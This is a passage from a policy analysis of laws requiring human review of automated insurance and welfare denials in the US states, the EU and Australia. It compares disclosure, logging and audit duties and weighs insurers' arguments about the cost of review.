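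Cigna denies that its PxDx system is an algorithm, but it could hardly deny that PxDx is a software tool, which SB 1120's broad definition also covers. The law requires insurers to keep these tools open to inspection by state regulators and to review their results periodically. It does not require insurers to publish those results, or regulators to inspect anything on a schedule.

Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* lists human-review laws in six other states: Arizona, Illinois, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska and Nevada. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical denial individually, use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This clearly excludes nominal review, but Arizona would still need something like an override rate or seeded test cases to know whether a director's judgment was independent. Maryland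 requires insurers to disclose in their quarterly denial reports to the state regulator whether they used algorithmic tools. Texas, which also restricts automated denials, lets its insurance commissioner audit an insurer's use of automated systems at any time.

These powers have produced few results. California's regulators do not appear to have announced a penalty under the software provisions of SB 1120. The most important ruling so far on who may refuse care in California came in the private lawsuit against Cigna and concerned an older part of state law.

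State laws also don't cover many of the patients in this debate. Federal standards override most state rules on Medicare Advantage, which is why UnitedHealth defeated most of the claims in the nH Predict case. States also generally cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves. Whether an Arizona medical director must use independent judgment therefore depends partly on who funds the patient's plan.

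The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law, but Congress could. Rules like Arizona's would be more likely to survive a federal ban on AI regulation, because they govern what a medical director must do, whether or not the insurer uses software.

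### Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when national law authorizes the automation, but the person must still have safeguards. For most decisions under these exceptions, the safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

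Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organization can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". Human oversight has to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and come from someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. The organization should also record how far people were involved, and at what stage, when it assesses the system's risks.

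At least one court has applied this test strictly. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's claim that employees had reviewed its decisions to block drivers accused of fraud. The court found that the employees' role was little more than symbolic, noting that Uber had not explained their qualifications or knowledge. In effect, Uber had to show that the review was real, whereas American plaintiffs have spent years trying to obtain evidence that human review was a formality.

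The EU's highest court widened Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

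The same reasoning could apply to an insurer's contractor whose forecast nearly always matches the day coverage ends, even if a physician signs each denial. A very low override rate would then count as legal evidence that the software made the decision. Green's objection to such tests still applies, because people should agree with accurate software most of the time. A judge who knew how reviewers responded to wrong recommendations could avoid mistaking agreement for proof that the software decided, but Article 22 doesn't require organizations to measure those responses.

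The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, developers must design them so that people can understand their limits, resist the tendency to trust them too much, and override or stop them. Those who use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the systems most relevant here.

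The EU AI Act covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, including health care. For private health insurance it lists only risk assessment and pricing, so a private insurer's tool for reviewing claims may not be covered. The Act also excludes software that only carries out fixed rules written by people. So Robodebt's averaging and the logic trees in Michigan's MiDAS would probably not count as AI, although they harmed far more people than any forecasting tool discussed here is known to have harmed.

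### Australia after Robodebt

Australia does not generally require a person to make welfare decisions. Its social security law lets the responsible department use a computer program to make them, and treats the results as the department's own decisions. In late 2024, the government consulted on a general framework for automated decisions in response to the Robodebt commission.

A narrower change takes effect on December 10, 2026. Organizations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes. They must also list decisions in which software does something "substantially and directly related" to the outcome, so having a person sign off does not remove the duty. A welfare recipient will be able to learn that software had a role in decisions like hers, but not how often staff disagreed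 with it.

| Rule | Person must decide? | Record of the review? | Outcomes published? | Outside inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | Yes, for medical denials | Case file, but no log of the review | Percentages only | CMS audits, without an error rate |
| WISeR pilot | Yes, for refusals | Log for claims reviewed before payment | Not routinely | CMS audits; letters released after a lawsuit |
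| California SB 1120 | Yes, for medical denials | Written policies on the tool | No | Regulator may inspect |
| GDPR Article 22 | Usually on request, if software alone decided | Guidelines ask for the degree of human involvement | No | Privacy regulators may investigate |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No, but people must be able to override | Automatic logs | No | Regulators may demand records |
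| Australian federal rules | No | No general duty | Significant tribunal rulings | Ombudsman may investigate |

### The insurers' case

Insurers have reasonable objections to more demanding rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring cites industry reports that 84 percent of surveyed insurers use AI or machine learning for tasks such as reviewing requests and detecting fraud. In the best case, this speeds up decisions and filters out waste, and officials defend Medicare's WISeR trial on similar grounds. However, doctors and patients describe the trial as "horrendous", according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

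The cost of careful review depends on the kind of denial. If a physician spent 15 minutes on each of the 4.1 million prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2024, the reviews would take about a million hours, or the work of roughly 500 full-time physicians. At $200 an hour, they would cost $205 million, or about $6 per member per year. Insurers could afford that, and they say physicians already do this work.

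Medicare Advantage insurers issued 56.2 million payment denials in 2018. Reviewing each for 15 minutes would take about 7,000 physicians working full time for a year and cost $2.8 billion. Many of those denials concern duplicate bills or wrong codes that no doctor needs to see. For small bills, it makes more sense to audit the software's rule and a sample of its results than to require a doctor's signature on every claim.

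Insurers also argue that software speeds up care when it only approves requests. German law partly accepts this argument. An insurer there may decide a claim automatically if it grants the request, or if it applies binding rules on treatment fees and lets the customer ask for human intervention when it pays less than the full claim. Automatic approval cannot wrongly refuse anyone, and requiring a physician to confirm it would only add delay. In WISeR, Innovaccer planned to approve every request until its unfinished software worked.

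But reviewers may be suspicious of the requests that such software leaves for them. An insurer could guard against this by also sending them some requests that the software would have approved, without saying which ones. None of the rules in the table requires this.

The delay argument is weaker for denials, because insurers usually decide well within the legal limit and have time for a closer look. WISeR's delays came largely from unfinished portals and backlogs. One request went unanswered for 83 days. According to Hanson, hospitals in Washington state said in an April survey that approval alone now took four to eight weeks, while patients used to have the procedure itself within about two weeks.

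Exempting reliable doctors can save more time than weakening the review. Under WISeR, a doctor or supplier who submits at least ten requests and has 90 percent approved can qualify to skip the process for a year or more. These exemptions remove the requests most likely to succeed from the figures, so a regulator should not treat the resulting rise in the denial rate as a sign of harsher review.

In June 2025, insurers' trade groups announced a voluntary pledge to improve prior authorization. The companies promised to require it for fewer services and, by 2027, to answer at least 80 percent of complete electronic requests in real time. They also promised that medical professionals would continue to review every request refused on clinical grounds, and said this standard was already in place.

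This part of the pledge changes nothing for an insurer that already has someone sign each denial. It sets no minimum for what the reviewer must read, and the insurers did not offer to publish override rates or let outsiders re-read a sample of denials. Signing denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors did with PxDx, could meet the pledge if an insurer used that method for prior authorization.
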